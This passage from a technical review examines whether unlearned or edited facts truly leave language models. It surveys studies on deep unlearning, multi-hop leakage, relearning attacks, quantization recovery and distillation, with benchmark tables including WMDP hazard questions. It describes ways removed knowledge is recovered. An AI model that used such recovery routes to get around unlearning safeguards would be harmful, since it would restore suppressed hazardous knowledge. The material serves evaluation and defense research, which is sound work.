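People also keep using information after accepting that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, volunteers read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentions paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one says the closet was empty. Many volunteers can repeat the correction but still mention the paint when they explain why there was so much smoke. An edited model that names Hartford as Spain's capital and then reasons from Madrid makes a similar mistake. If knowledge required every trace of the old belief to be gone, these volunteers would never have learned that the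 closet was empty.

The continued influence effect tends to shrink in people when the correction offers another cause for the fire, such as arson, because they then have another explanation to replace the paint. An edit always supplies a replacement, so a person told about Hartford would have less reason to fall back on Madrid than the volunteers had to fall back on the paint. The effect therefore excuses only some of the edited model's errors.

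## Is an unlearned fact still reachable through other questions?

Unlearning should stop a model from using a fact at all, whereas an edit works if the model uses the new fact wherever it is relevant. A model that has unlearned that Elon Musk runs Tesla should be unable to name Tesla's CEO, however the question is worded. It should also be unable to use the fact as an unstated step in answering another question, such as "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?", which requires knowing who the CEO is.

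If a model fails one of these tests, it may still have the fact because the unlearning blocked only some questions about it. But it may also have lost the fact and worked it out again from facts it kept. Similarly, a reader of the Harry Potter novels who has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can work it out if she remembers who their parents are. Her answer wouldn't show that she had remembered it all along.

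Someone who wants private information removed will be unhappy whether the model kept it or recovered it some other way, but only information the model kept counts against the claim that unlearned facts behave like lost knowledge.

### A family with one fact removed

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied how a model's other facts can give a removed one away. In a case based on their main example, a model holds four facts about an invented family:

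1. Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross.
2. Camila's husband is Xavier Ross.
3. Wyatt's father is Xavier.
4. Xavier's child is Wyatt.

If a researcher removes the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child, it can still be deduced from the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier and Wyatt's father is Xavier, under the rule that a child of a woman's husband is also her child. Removing the fact about Wyatt's father as well doesn't prevent this, because another fact gives the same link between Xavier and Wyatt. The researcher has to remove either the fact that Xavier is Camila's husband or both facts linking Xavier to Wyatt.

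Wu and colleagues call a fact deeply unlearned if nobody can deduce it from the remaining facts. If K is the model's facts, U the removed ones and R the rules of deduction, then fact k is deeply unlearned when it is not in Ω(K∖U, R), the set of everything that follows from the remaining facts by those rules. A minimal deep unlearning set is a set of removals that achieves this but would fail if any one of them were left out. The example has two such sets, {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}.

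They score a method by its recall, the share of a minimal set that it removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. A method that removes facts 1 and 3 has removed half of {1, 2} and two thirds of {1, 3, 4}, so its recall is 0.67, but anyone can still deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child. Whenever recall is below 1, at least one route to the fact remains.

The rule about husbands and fathers can fail in real life, since Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. Wu and colleagues treat it as always true in the families they invented.

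Their test set has 100 people, 400 family relationships, 300 biographical details such as jobs and birthplaces, and 48 rules. They fine-tuned four models on it, the largest being Llama 3 8B, and used four unlearning methods to remove 55 facts, one at a time. Gradient ascent removed the target fact itself with little damage. But no method reached a recall of 0.8 while preserving 80% of the facts that should have stayed. The best result was gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, which preserved 77%. Losing 23% of those facts is a lot of damage for removing one, and a recall of 0.8 is a lenient target when some facts have minimal sets of more than ten.

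The methods received only the target fact, with no information about which supporting facts to remove. They could raise recall only by unlearning more aggressively, which did the most damage to facts similar to the target. When gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8 on the two Llama models, it preserved more than 80% of the biographical details but only about 60% of the family relationships.

Wu and colleagues applied the deduction rules themselves rather than asking the models to. Their results show that a questioner could get facts 2 and 3 from the model and draw the conclusion, which is a weaker finding than the model drawing it. Llama 3 8B probably wouldn't draw the conclusion in an immediate answer, because Balesni and colleagues found that it couldn't combine two newly taught facts without writing out the steps.

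### Questions that use the removed fact silently

Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Chains*, removed some of MQuAKE's original, unedited facts from two small chat models, then asked the models multi-hop questions that depend on those facts. Most of the questions relied on one removed fact. The score is the share of questions for which the model ranked the right answer first.

Choi and colleagues tested three unlearning methods, and all three severely damaged the models unless the training also included facts the models were supposed to keep. The table shows results for NPO with that extra training, after about 520 facts were removed.

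| Model | Removed facts, asked directly (%) | Kept facts, asked directly (%) | Multi-hop, with a removed fact (%) | Multi-hop, kept facts only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 98.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 66.8 | 94.4 | 90.0 | 95.4 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, before | 89.1 | 87.7 | 81.4 | 81.5 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, after | 36.6 | 73.3 | 88.5 | 90.2 |

Unlearning hardly affected scores on the multi-hop questions. Llama's score fell by 8 points on questions that involved a removed fact, but it also fell by 3 points on the others. Phi's scores rose on both kinds of question.

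Part of the explanation is that many of the facts targeted for unlearning were never removed. Llama still got two thirds of the targeted facts right when asked directly. But that can't be the whole explanation. If each multi-hop question relied on one targeted fact, and the facts were spread evenly over the questions, then Llama got at least 23% of the multi-hop questions right (90.0 − 66.8) despite failing the direct question about the same fact, and Phi did so on at least 52% (88.5 − 36.6).

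In those cases the fact may have survived for one kind of question and not for another, much as edited models kept Madrid as Spain's capital for questions that reached Spain late. But some of the right answers may not have needed the removed fact. For example, one question asks which continent a sports team's country is in. Before any unlearning, Llama named the United Kingdom, which Choi and colleagues count as the wrong country, and still answered "Europe". Ranking the right answer first also seems to be an easy test. Llama's written answers to the multi-hop questions overlapped only slightly with the correct ones, scoring 29.2 out of 100 before unlearning and 29.1 after.

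As a remedy, Choi and colleagues propose a filter that splits each question into smaller ones and has the original model answer them. If the unlearned model assigns any of those answers too low a probability, the system replies that it doesn't know. With the filter, Llama's score fell from 90.0% to 7.4% on multi-hop questions that involve a removed fact, and from 95.4% to 86.2% on the other multi-hop questions. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter removes nothing from the weights.

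Adversarial prompts have also recovered answers that models had supposedly lost, and *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes such recovery attempts in its benchmark.

### Support that falls short of proof

Outside invented families, other facts usually make a removed fact likely without proving it. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested this with ordinary facts from a database derived largely from Wikipedia. They removed 200 facts from each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They asked the unlearned model about facts that connect the subject of a removed fact to its object in up to three steps, and kept those it affirmed with reasonable confidence. Another model, o4-mini, rated from 0 to 5 how strongly these facts together supported the removed one. The effectiveness score is the relative fall in this rating, so 1 means complete removal and 0 means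 no change.

One removed fact was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model's uncertainty about it rose from 0.25 to 1.13 bits, where 0 is certainty and 1.58 is the maximum for a choice between "yes", "no" and "unknown". But its uncertainty stayed fairly low for two related claims, that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties (0.51 bits) and that this company owns Brookfield Place (0.44 bits). The judge inferred the removed fact from those two. This is a sensible guess, but a firm can be known for its work for a company without having designed every building the company owns.

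In most runs, taking the related facts into account lowered the effectiveness score by at least 20%. Some of these percentages are misleading. In one run the score fell 74%, from 0.027 to 0.007, but the method had removed almost nothing to begin with.

The two scores also show roughly how much each kind of failure contributes. In one of the better runs, with NPO on Llama, the score was 0.690 when the judge was given only the model's confidence in the removed fact itself, and 0.585 when it was given the related facts too. So about 0.31 of the original support came from the fact itself, and the related facts added about 0.105. By this estimate, three quarters of the surviving support came from the fact itself. The estimate is crude because the two scores start from different baselines.

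### Cutting the supporting facts

If a model can still infer a removed fact from supporting facts, a researcher can try to remove some of those as well. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) weight each supporting fact by the model's confidence in it, on the assumption that a confidently held fact is a greater loss. They then choose the set with the lowest total weight whose removal blocks every such inference. Suppose the model holds the fact about Camila's husband with confidence 0.9, and the two facts linking Xavier and Wyatt with 0.6 and 0.7. The fact about the husband has a weight of 0.9 and the other two have a combined weight of 1.3, so the method removes the fact about the husband.

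They tried this with 100 facts about the Harry Potter novels on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, which are larger and newer than any model in the three studies above. They compared removing only the target facts, removing all the supporting facts their search had found, and removing the cheapest set. The table shows results for NPO with training on facts to keep. The route score runs from 0 (supporting routes as strong as before) to 1 (all broken). The last column gives the share of other nearby facts for which the model's answer stayed the same.

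| Model | What was removed | Route score | Nearby answers unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.555 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and cheapest set | 0.883 | 89.1 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 0.387 | 92.6 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 19.6 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and cheapest set | 0.583 | 84.4 |

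The least disruptive set broke most routes on Qwen with modest disruption, but left many usable on Gemma. The method also becomes less effective with more targets. Averaged over five unlearning methods on Qwen, the route score fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

When Wang and colleagues retrained all of Qwen's weights against the targets alone, four of the five unlearning methods scored between 0.79 and 0.84 on breaking routes they were not trained to break. These results don't fit well with the paper's description of ordinary unlearning as leaving the supporting facts intact. Many of the 100 targets presumably support one another, since they concern the same characters, and this may explain the high scores. When training adjusted far fewer parameters, the same five methods scored between −0.64 and 0.11, so the routes mostly survived and some became stronger.

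### Telling inference from incomplete removal

None of these scores alone can show that a model lost a fact and then inferred it. Wang and colleagues measure the model's confidence in the supporting facts. Wei and colleagues use o4-mini to make the inferences, and it may find connections that the unlearned model would miss. Choi and colleagues test the model's own answers, but a right answer could come from a fact that survived unlearning, an inference or a lucky guess.

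A control model would help distinguish what remains of an unlearned fact from what a model can infer or guess. Using Wu and colleagues' invented families, a researcher could train a second model on everything except the fact about Camila's child. Any correct answers it gives about her child must come from inference or guessing, because it was never trained on that fact. If the unlearned model does better on the same questions, it still retains some of the original fact.

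It is hard to retrain a large model without one ordinary fact, so tests on pretrained knowledge need another approach. One option is to remove facts that nothing else implies, such as an obscure person's date of birth. If the date comes back, the model can't have deduced it. Relearning tests use held-out facts for the same reason. Another option is to ask about the unlearned fact before and after removing the facts that support it. If the model stops giving the answer only after they are removed, it probably inferred the answer from them, provided that removing them didn't damage its answers more generally.

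### How far the damage spreads

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured what else a model loses when it unlearns a subject. They took 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions and found Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from each topic, with distance based on similarity in meaning. A language model then wrote 352,961 multiple-choice questions from these articles.

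One study tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. With every method, accuracy fell most on questions near the unlearned target and less on more distant ones. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as distance increased, while TAR and gradient difference caused steep losses that persisted at all distances. ELM's curves were nearly identical on three other models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, as were those of RMU, another method, on the one other model tested, so the pattern seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

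The models also lost much more accuracy on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the same or neighbouring topics. Rinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the underlying concepts largely in place. That may be right, but their new questions ask about other facts, taken from Wikipedia, rather than rewording the old questions. A model could lose a specialised fact about a virus while keeping the facts about it found in an encyclopedia. Asking for the same facts in new words would test the claim better.

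The fading curve resembles the way an edit spreads to facts that the model represents similarly. This pattern doesn't fit what deep unlearning requires. The fact that Camila has a sister is close to the fact about her child but doesn't help reveal it, so it should be kept. The fact about her husband must be removed if Xavier's link to Wyatt is kept. A method whose effects spread by similarity will tend to damage both the sister fact and the husband fact.

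Better tools could preserve the fact about the sister. But no method can keep the identities of Camila's husband and Wyatt's father in the model and also stop anyone from deducing who Camila's child is. When a fact has many connections, a researcher has to either remove some true and harmless facts along with it or accept that it can still be deduced.

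## If a little training brings a fact back, was it there all along?

An unlearned model can fail every question about a fact and then answer correctly after a short training run. But if the training text stated the fact, the model may have learned it again, as any model would. For example, if an unlearned model is taught that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 and then gives that date, we can't tell from its answer whether it still had the date before the training.

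Some researchers time the relearning instead, assuming that a model that relearns quickly must have kept something. That requires a baseline, because nobody knows how quickly a model that had really lost the facts would learn them. Some unlearning methods also slow all further training, so slow relearning doesn't show that the facts are gone.

### Training on other facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid both problems by testing the model on held-out facts.

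The paper starts from a strict definition of removal. If the World Health Organization had begun in 1949 instead of 1948, the training text would have given that year, and the original model's weights would have been different. After complete removal, the weights should give no clue as to which year is right. In symbols, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the right answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

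Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger test it indirectly. They collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, unlearn all of them, retrain the model on four fifths of them, and test it on the held-out fifth. Retraining uses only the weights and the retraining facts, so if those facts contain no information about the held-out ones, accuracy above chance must come from information that was still in the weights after unlearning.

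They used four sets of facts with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Three contain facts from pretraining: the years of major 20th-century events, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. They sorted MMLU by subject so that the retraining and held-out questions came from different fields. The fourth set contains birth years for randomly generated names, and they had to teach the model these facts first. Each run used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing.

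The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger used plain sentences to unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the models. The main comparison included only models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the material they were meant to keep.

For all three methods, retraining brought accuracy on held-out ordinary facts close to its original level. The recovery rate was at least 88%.

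### What a recovery rate measures

Suppose a model answers 80% of the held-out questions correctly before unlearning and 30% afterwards. After retraining on other removed facts, it answers 70% correctly. It lost 50 points and regained 40, or 80% of the loss.

Deeb and Roger instead calculate the rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model stays at 80%, the rate in this example is 70/80, or 87.5%.

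The recovery rate gives some credit for guessing. With four options per question, a model that had lost everything would score about 25%, which gives a recovery rate of 31%. If we count only accuracy above 25%, the model in the example has regained 45 of the original 55 points, or 82%. So a recovery rate of 88% still means that most of the knowledge survived, though less than 88% of it.

The reported scores may also be slightly high, because Deeb and Roger chose the learning rate and stopping point that gave the best results on the held-out questions. They estimate that the number of questions makes the scores uncertain by about 5.5 points either way. Neither effect is large enough to change the conclusion for ordinary facts.

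### Checking the test itself

The held-out test works only if the facts are independent. To check this, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never learned the invented birthdays and trained it on four fifths of them. Its best score on the rest was 31.2%, only a little above guessing. So, at least on this set, practice with the format can't explain a return to near the original accuracy.

They also checked whether the test detects facts that are certainly present. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half. The layers that had learned the birthdays didn't change, so the facts were still there. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the ones they meant to keep. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the other unlearned ones to 83%.

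Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so aggressively that accuracy on material the model was supposed to retain dropped to 25%, further training still brought back most of the historical dates.

The exception was the set of invented birthdays in the main experiment. The recovery rate there was also high for RMU, but it stayed below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a brief extra training run are more superficial and easier to reverse than facts learned in pretraining. This is another reason not to rely on TOFU alone, since the facts about its fictional authors are also recent additions to the model. But with only one such set, it is uncertain how general the difference is.

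A failure to recover is harder to interpret. For example, a model might give an answer only when its score is above zero, and each removed fact might have a strength of 3. If unlearning subtracted 4 from all of them through one shared mechanism, every score would fall to −1, and retraining on some facts would undo the suppression for the rest. But if unlearning suppressed each fact separately, retraining would bring back only the retrained facts. The model still wouldn't give the held-out facts, even though their strength of 3 was intact. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test can show that a fact is still present but can't guarantee that it is gone.

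### Newer methods, compared at equal forgetting

Recent methods hold up much better under the same test. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B with several combinations of methods. The table shows their results for WMDP's computer security questions. Accuracy is the average probability the model gives to the right option, and the last column is its score on MMLU, a check for general damage.

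| Method | After unlearning (%) | After retraining on other facts (%) | MMLU after unlearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1 | 57.0 | 61.3 |
| NPO | 23.9 | 57.1 | 60.6 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 | 65.3 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

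The older methods in the first rows are almost completely reversible. The others build on MLP Breaking, which trains the model so that its MLP outputs on the forget set become perpendicular to the original ones. CIR removes widely shared directions from each training update, and SAM steers training toward weights where small changes do little to undo the unlearning. MCU is Xiao and colleagues' own addition.

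Xiao and colleagues designed the unlearning method MCU around an explanation of why facts come back. Across the texts in a forget set, a model's hidden states vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along thousands of others. The researchers found that unlearning mostly changes the states along the few dominant directions, and that retraining mostly reverses those changes. MCU leaves the dominant directions out when it calculates how far to push the states, so more of the change falls on the minor ones.

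Under a simplified model of training, they derive the share of the change that retraining reverses along a direction with variance σ² after T steps:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where c is a constant. Suppose cT = 3. Along a dominant direction with a variance of 1, retraining reverses 95% of the change. Along a minor direction with a variance of 0.01, it reverses 3%.

By this formula, running the same retraining 100 times as long would reverse 95% of the minor change too. Xiao and colleagues also argue that even very long training wouldn't reverse it, because different examples push the minor directions in conflicting ways that cancel out. But both arguments are about what retraining can recover, and a fact could survive in the weights even if this kind of training can't recover it.

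Comparing methods by how much accuracy returns can also mislead. If two unlearned models both reach 40% after retraining, one from 20% and the other from 35%, the second regained less only because it had forgotten less. Xiao and colleagues therefore saved the model after every pass through the unlearning data, retrained each saved version and compared versions with nearly equal accuracy after unlearning. On the security questions, retraining raised accuracy from 23.6% to 38.9% without MCU and from 23.9% to 32.6% with it. On biology questions, accuracy rose from 23.2% to 29.6% without MCU and from 22.8% to 25.4% with it.

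This comparison covers only one pair of methods, and the test sets are small. A fifth of the 203 security questions is about 41, and a fifth of the 144 biology questions is about 29, so the 4-point difference in biology is about one question. MCU is also not always the best addition. Xiao and colleagues write that MCU with CIR beats all other configurations, but an appendix shows that SAM did better on the security questions, as in the table. MCU did better on the other two sets.

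The broader result seems more secure. Several recent combinations keep held-out accuracy far below the original level without damaging the model's general abilities. Xiao and colleagues also trained unlearned models to reproduce the original model's MLP outputs on the retraining facts. This brought accuracy on held-out security questions back to 58.6% for the model unlearned with gradient ascent, but only to 28.7% for the one unlearned with the combination that includes MCU. If that second model still holds the facts, they are much harder to retrieve than the ones that earlier methods suppressed.

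### When nothing comes back because the model is broken

A model can also resist retraining because unlearning has ruined it. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B and briefly retrained eleven of the resulting models on 50 documents from the forget set. The table shows some of the results. General accuracy is the score on MMLU subjects unrelated to the targets, and the last column averages the gains on WMDP's biology and security questions.

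| Method | Biology, after unlearning (%) | Biology, after retraining (%) | General accuracy, after unlearning (%) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.8 | – | 65.7 | – |
| ATU | 69.8 | 70.5 | 65.7 | 0.3 |
| RMU | 32.9 | 69.4 | 64.7 | 27.4 |
| NPO | 52.9 | 69.4 | 62.9 | 15.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.7 | 26.8 | 0.0 |
| LoKU+FILA | 23.4 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 1.2 |

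Three of these methods gained almost nothing. ATU had nothing to regain because it hadn't removed anything. Gradient ascent and LoKU+FILA had reduced the model to guessing on every subject, so we can learn little about the targeted facts from the lack of recovery.

TRIAGE is a set of measurements that separates such cases using the model's internals. It uses the average squared gradient to calculate how strongly the model's predictions on a given kind of text depend on each weight. It then measures how much unlearning changed these values for the targeted text, for related text that the model should keep, and for general text from Wikipedia. RMU changed the values by 7.1% for the targeted text and 0.2% for general text, while gradient ascent changed them by 4.2% and 15.3%. Ataee and Triantafillou class a method as globally destructive when the change for general text is at least three quarters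 of the larger of the other two changes.

These classes don't always predict recovery. Gradient ascent also counts as globally destructive on Zephyr-7B, yet that model regained 16.5 points. An ordinary test of general accuracy would also have shown which models in the table were broken. As Ataee and Triantafillou say, a large internal change doesn't prove that any knowledge is gone. Researchers should check that a model still works before treating its resistance as evidence of forgetting.

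Relearning is unlikely to explain most of RMU's 27-point gain, although this wasn't a held-out test and the 50 training documents, which came from the forget set, may have contained some of the answers. RMU's model regained about 465 of the 1,273 biology questions, which is a lot to learn from 50 documents. The ATU model had the same training and gained less than a point, even though it was getting 30% of the questions wrong. The models unlearned with RMU and NPO also started from very different scores and both ended at 69.4%, just below the original 69.8%, as one would expect if the training restored old facts and taught few new ones.

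### Topic or sentence form

When retraining brings back facts that the retraining text doesn't mention, the text's topic seems to trigger their return. In experiments on unlearned Harry Potter trivia from BLUR, a benchmark that Hu, Kale and colleagues introduced in 2025, descriptions of Harry Potter brought back more of the trivia than general text about wizards did. The general text brought back more than meaningless filler.

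Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that this ordering came largely from the design of the experiments. Each model trained for a fixed number of passes over its retraining text, so models given larger sets got more training. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when the experimenters measured it. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues gave every set the same number of training steps and recorded the best result at any point, text on related topics lost most of its advantage. For Harry Potter, even the filler text worked about as well as the descriptions.

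They then used TOFU to compare retraining on the same topic with retraining on the same sentence form. They made a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model unlearn ten of the invented authors, then tested it on questions about an author's full name, such as the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. One retraining set contained other kinds of questions about the same ten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other contained questions about the full names of authors the model had not unlearned.

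Similarity of form was scored from 0 to 1, based on how many single-character changes it takes to turn one sentence into another. The set with the same form scored 0.45, and the set with the same topic scored 0.23.

For all three unlearning methods tested, training on the same form brought back more names than training on the same topic. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the same form restored some names within a few steps, while training on the same topic restored none. With an unlearning method called SCRUB, training on the same form restored all the names.

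Word order alone may explain why training on the same-topic set helped so little. Its questions and answers contain the names the model is supposed to produce, but in the published example the name comes before the birthplace, while the test gives the birthplace and asks for the name. Models that learn a fact in one order usually can't reverse it. The comparison therefore doesn't completely isolate the effect of sentence form. A fairer same-topic set would use different wording but still go from description to name.

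### A fact or a way of answering?

These results suggest that the training restores a way of answering. Gradient ascent on questions about full names may teach a model to avoid answering that kind of question, and training on other authors' names would then undo this. Yoon, Hong and colleagues propose a remedy that fits this explanation. They reword the forget set into many sentence forms before unlearning, and report that this suppresses recovery and speeds up forgetting.

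But relearning how to answer can't give the model the name. Facts about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an author born in Taipei, don't help it work out that the author born in Kuwait City is called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The test accepts only the full name, so a lucky guess is very unlikely. If the model writes the name after training on other authors, the name came from its existing weights, and the training restored its readiness to answer.

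The same reasoning applies to Deeb and Roger's multiple-choice tests. Practice may well restore the model's habit of choosing the option it considers most likely. A model that had lost the dates would then choose confidently but be right only about a quarter of the time. In their MMLU tests, the retraining and held-out questions came from different subjects, so the results also suggest that retraining on one subject can bring back facts from another.

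So sentence form helps explain why the facts come back, and it doesn't undermine the inference that they were still there. But a weak recovery may not mean that the facts are gone. If a researcher retrains with text in an unsuitable form, the facts may stay hidden and the unlearning may look more thorough than it is.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization, a common way to save memory by storing a model's weights at lower precision, can also bring facts back without any training. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with unlearning methods that also try to preserve general performance, models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge on average at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits.

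Four bits can represent only 16 values, so they are widely spaced. Suppose the available values include 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. A weight of 0.52 in the original model rounds to 0.5. If unlearning moves it to 0.54, it still rounds to 0.5. When most of the changes are this small, the rounded unlearned model is nearly the same as the rounded original, and it gives the original's answers.

Facts that return when the weights are rounded are especially clean evidence of retention. Rounding follows a fixed rule and uses no text, so it can't supply the facts or any cues to them. Whatever the rounded model can answer must have been recoverable from the unlearned weights. However, rounding detects only facts that were suppressed by small weight changes, so an unlearning method could pass this test simply by making larger ones.

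### A model that never saw the facts

The best control for a relearning test is a model that never had the facts, as suggested for the invented families, given the same retraining as the unlearned model. Suppose this control reaches 50% in the example where accuracy went from 80% to 30% and back to 70%, because many of the answers are easy to guess. The unlearned model's 70% is then 20 points above the control, compared with 30 points for the original model, so about two thirds of the original advantage remains instead of 80%.

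Deeb and Roger could build such a control for their invented birthdays. For facts from pretraining, the control requires training a new model on filtered data. They consider this impractical as an unlearning method, but it is feasible as an experiment with smaller models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. These models resisted extended further training on the missing subject far better than models with safeguards added after training.

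Filtering has its own weaknesses as a control. The filter may miss some documents, and a model may infer a missing fact from others it has learned. Because filtering removes whole documents, the control may also lack many other facts.

Another control is distillation, in which a researcher trains a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The new model copies the old one's behavior without inheriting its weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues found that these copies relearned the removed material more slowly than the unlearned models they imitated.

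That difference is strong evidence that ordinary unlearning leaves something behind. If two models behave alike but one regains the material much faster, the obvious explanation is something that remains in its weights. It is less clear how much of what remains is specific facts, because the original model may also have kept general skills in the subject that make any new fact about it easier to learn. Testing the copies on held-out facts would help to separate retained facts from general skills.

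### Savings in human memory

Psychologists faced the same problem with people long before machine unlearning. In 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he had forgotten them, and measured how much time he saved when learning them again. If a list took 20 minutes the first time and 12 minutes the second, the savings were 8 minutes, or 40%. After a month, he still saved about a fifth of the original time.

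Ebbinghaus relearned the same material he had forgotten, but his method still gives evidence of retention because it compares the relearning time with the time the list took when it was new. The same approach could work for language models if researchers compared an unlearned model with one that had never seen the facts. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose a related measure, mainly for image models. It adds up how far a model's error stays above its final level while the model relearns the removed data. A low total means fast relearning, but it can't show that anything remained without a similar comparison.

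Savings also show that forgetting comes in degrees. A person who can't recall a single syllable but relearns the list in half the time it first took hasn't lost everything, although nobody would say she still knows it. Similarly, an unlearned model that regains its facts after retraining had kept information about them, even though it couldn't output them beforehand.

The held-out test goes further than Ebbinghaus did by measuring whether relearning some items restores others. Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut's 1987 paper, *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, reported this effect in a small neural network. The network learned a set of associations, then lost them when it learned new ones. Retraining it on some of the old associations also improved its performance on the other old ones.

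Nobody had trained that network to hide anything. Its associations shared weights, so learning new ones disturbed all the old ones together, and retraining some of the old ones partly restored the rest. Recovery on held-out facts therefore doesn't show that unlearning taught a model to suppress facts it still stores. The same recovery can happen whenever many facts share weights and something shifts those weights without erasing the differences between the facts.

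## Do the failures count against the word "knowledge" or against the tools?

Unlearned facts often come back, and edits often don't spread to related facts. Niu and colleagues conclude from the failures of editing that the MLP layers, where ROME makes its changes, store no knowledge at all. They argue that these layers store "token expression patterns", which influence the words a model produces but are not facts or rules of grammar.

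Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Someone who knows a fact knows it however it is expressed. If they know that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, they also know that Canada's capital is Ottawa.
2. What an MLP edit changes doesn't carry over from one expression of a fact to another.
3. An MLP edit changes whatever the MLP layers store about the fact.
4. So what the MLP layers store about a fact is not knowledge.

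Niu and colleagues don't state step 3, but the argument needs it, because otherwise the instability could be a property of the edit alone. Their evidence for step 2 includes the symmetry and synonym tests, which ROME's edits passed only 24% to 58% of the time. The rest of the evidence for that step comes from grammar.

### The grammar experiments

In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that a model stores each fact in a few "knowledge neurons". A neuron here is one of the numbers in the list k between an MLP's two matrices. Niu and colleagues asked whether the method for finding these neurons would also find neurons for a rule of grammar. If it did, finding neurons for "Ottawa" would not specifically indicate factual knowledge.

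The search scores each neuron by its influence on the answer. It raises the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value w and adds up how strongly the answer's probability P responds along the way:

score = w ∫₀¹ P′(γw) dγ.

By the rules of calculus, this equals P(w) − P(0), the probability lost when that neuron alone is switched off. The search keeps neurons that score at least a fifth of the maximum in at least 70% of the prompts, then adjusts the 70% threshold until between two and five neurons remain. Finding only a few neurons is therefore partly a result of the method, so it is more informative if the same ones keep turning up.

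Niu and colleagues found separate neurons in BERT for singular and plural determiners. They used 1,000 sentence pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", which differ only in the determiner. Their search identified the same neuron for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those", and a different one for most combinations with "this" or "that". It didn't identify either neuron for determiners of the opposite number. Switching off the plural neuron also made "two", "several" and "various" less probable, although the search hadn't used those words.

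But switching off the neurons rarely changed BERT's choice. The share of pairs in which it preferred the right determiner fell from 100% to 94.8%, and in three similar tests the drop was between 2.0 and 2.7 points. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but usually precedes a plural one. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than the rule itself.

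The result for "scattered" is good evidence about that one neuron, but the small drops are weaker evidence against MLP layers in general. BERT has nearly 37,000 MLP neurons. It still gets 94.8% of the pairs right without the ones the search picked out, so much of what it uses to choose the determiner must be elsewhere, possibly in other MLP neurons. In a related test, where BERT had to choose between "store" and "stores" after "that grocery", the search found around 30 neurons each for singular and plural.

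The same method works badly on facts. Niu and colleagues cite results from *Editing Large Language Models*, in which the method installed the new answer in only 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. This counts against the claim that a few neurons store a fact. But an edit that fails on its own prompt can't test step 2, because there is no new fact to check for stability. Step 2 therefore depends mainly on ROME.

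Niu and colleagues also found that grammar and facts were about equally easy to trace to neurons, and that both sets of neurons were in the top layers. They suggest that a single mechanism handles both. That may be true, but a memory that holds rules of grammar could also hold facts.

### Editing a fact where the model doesn't keep it

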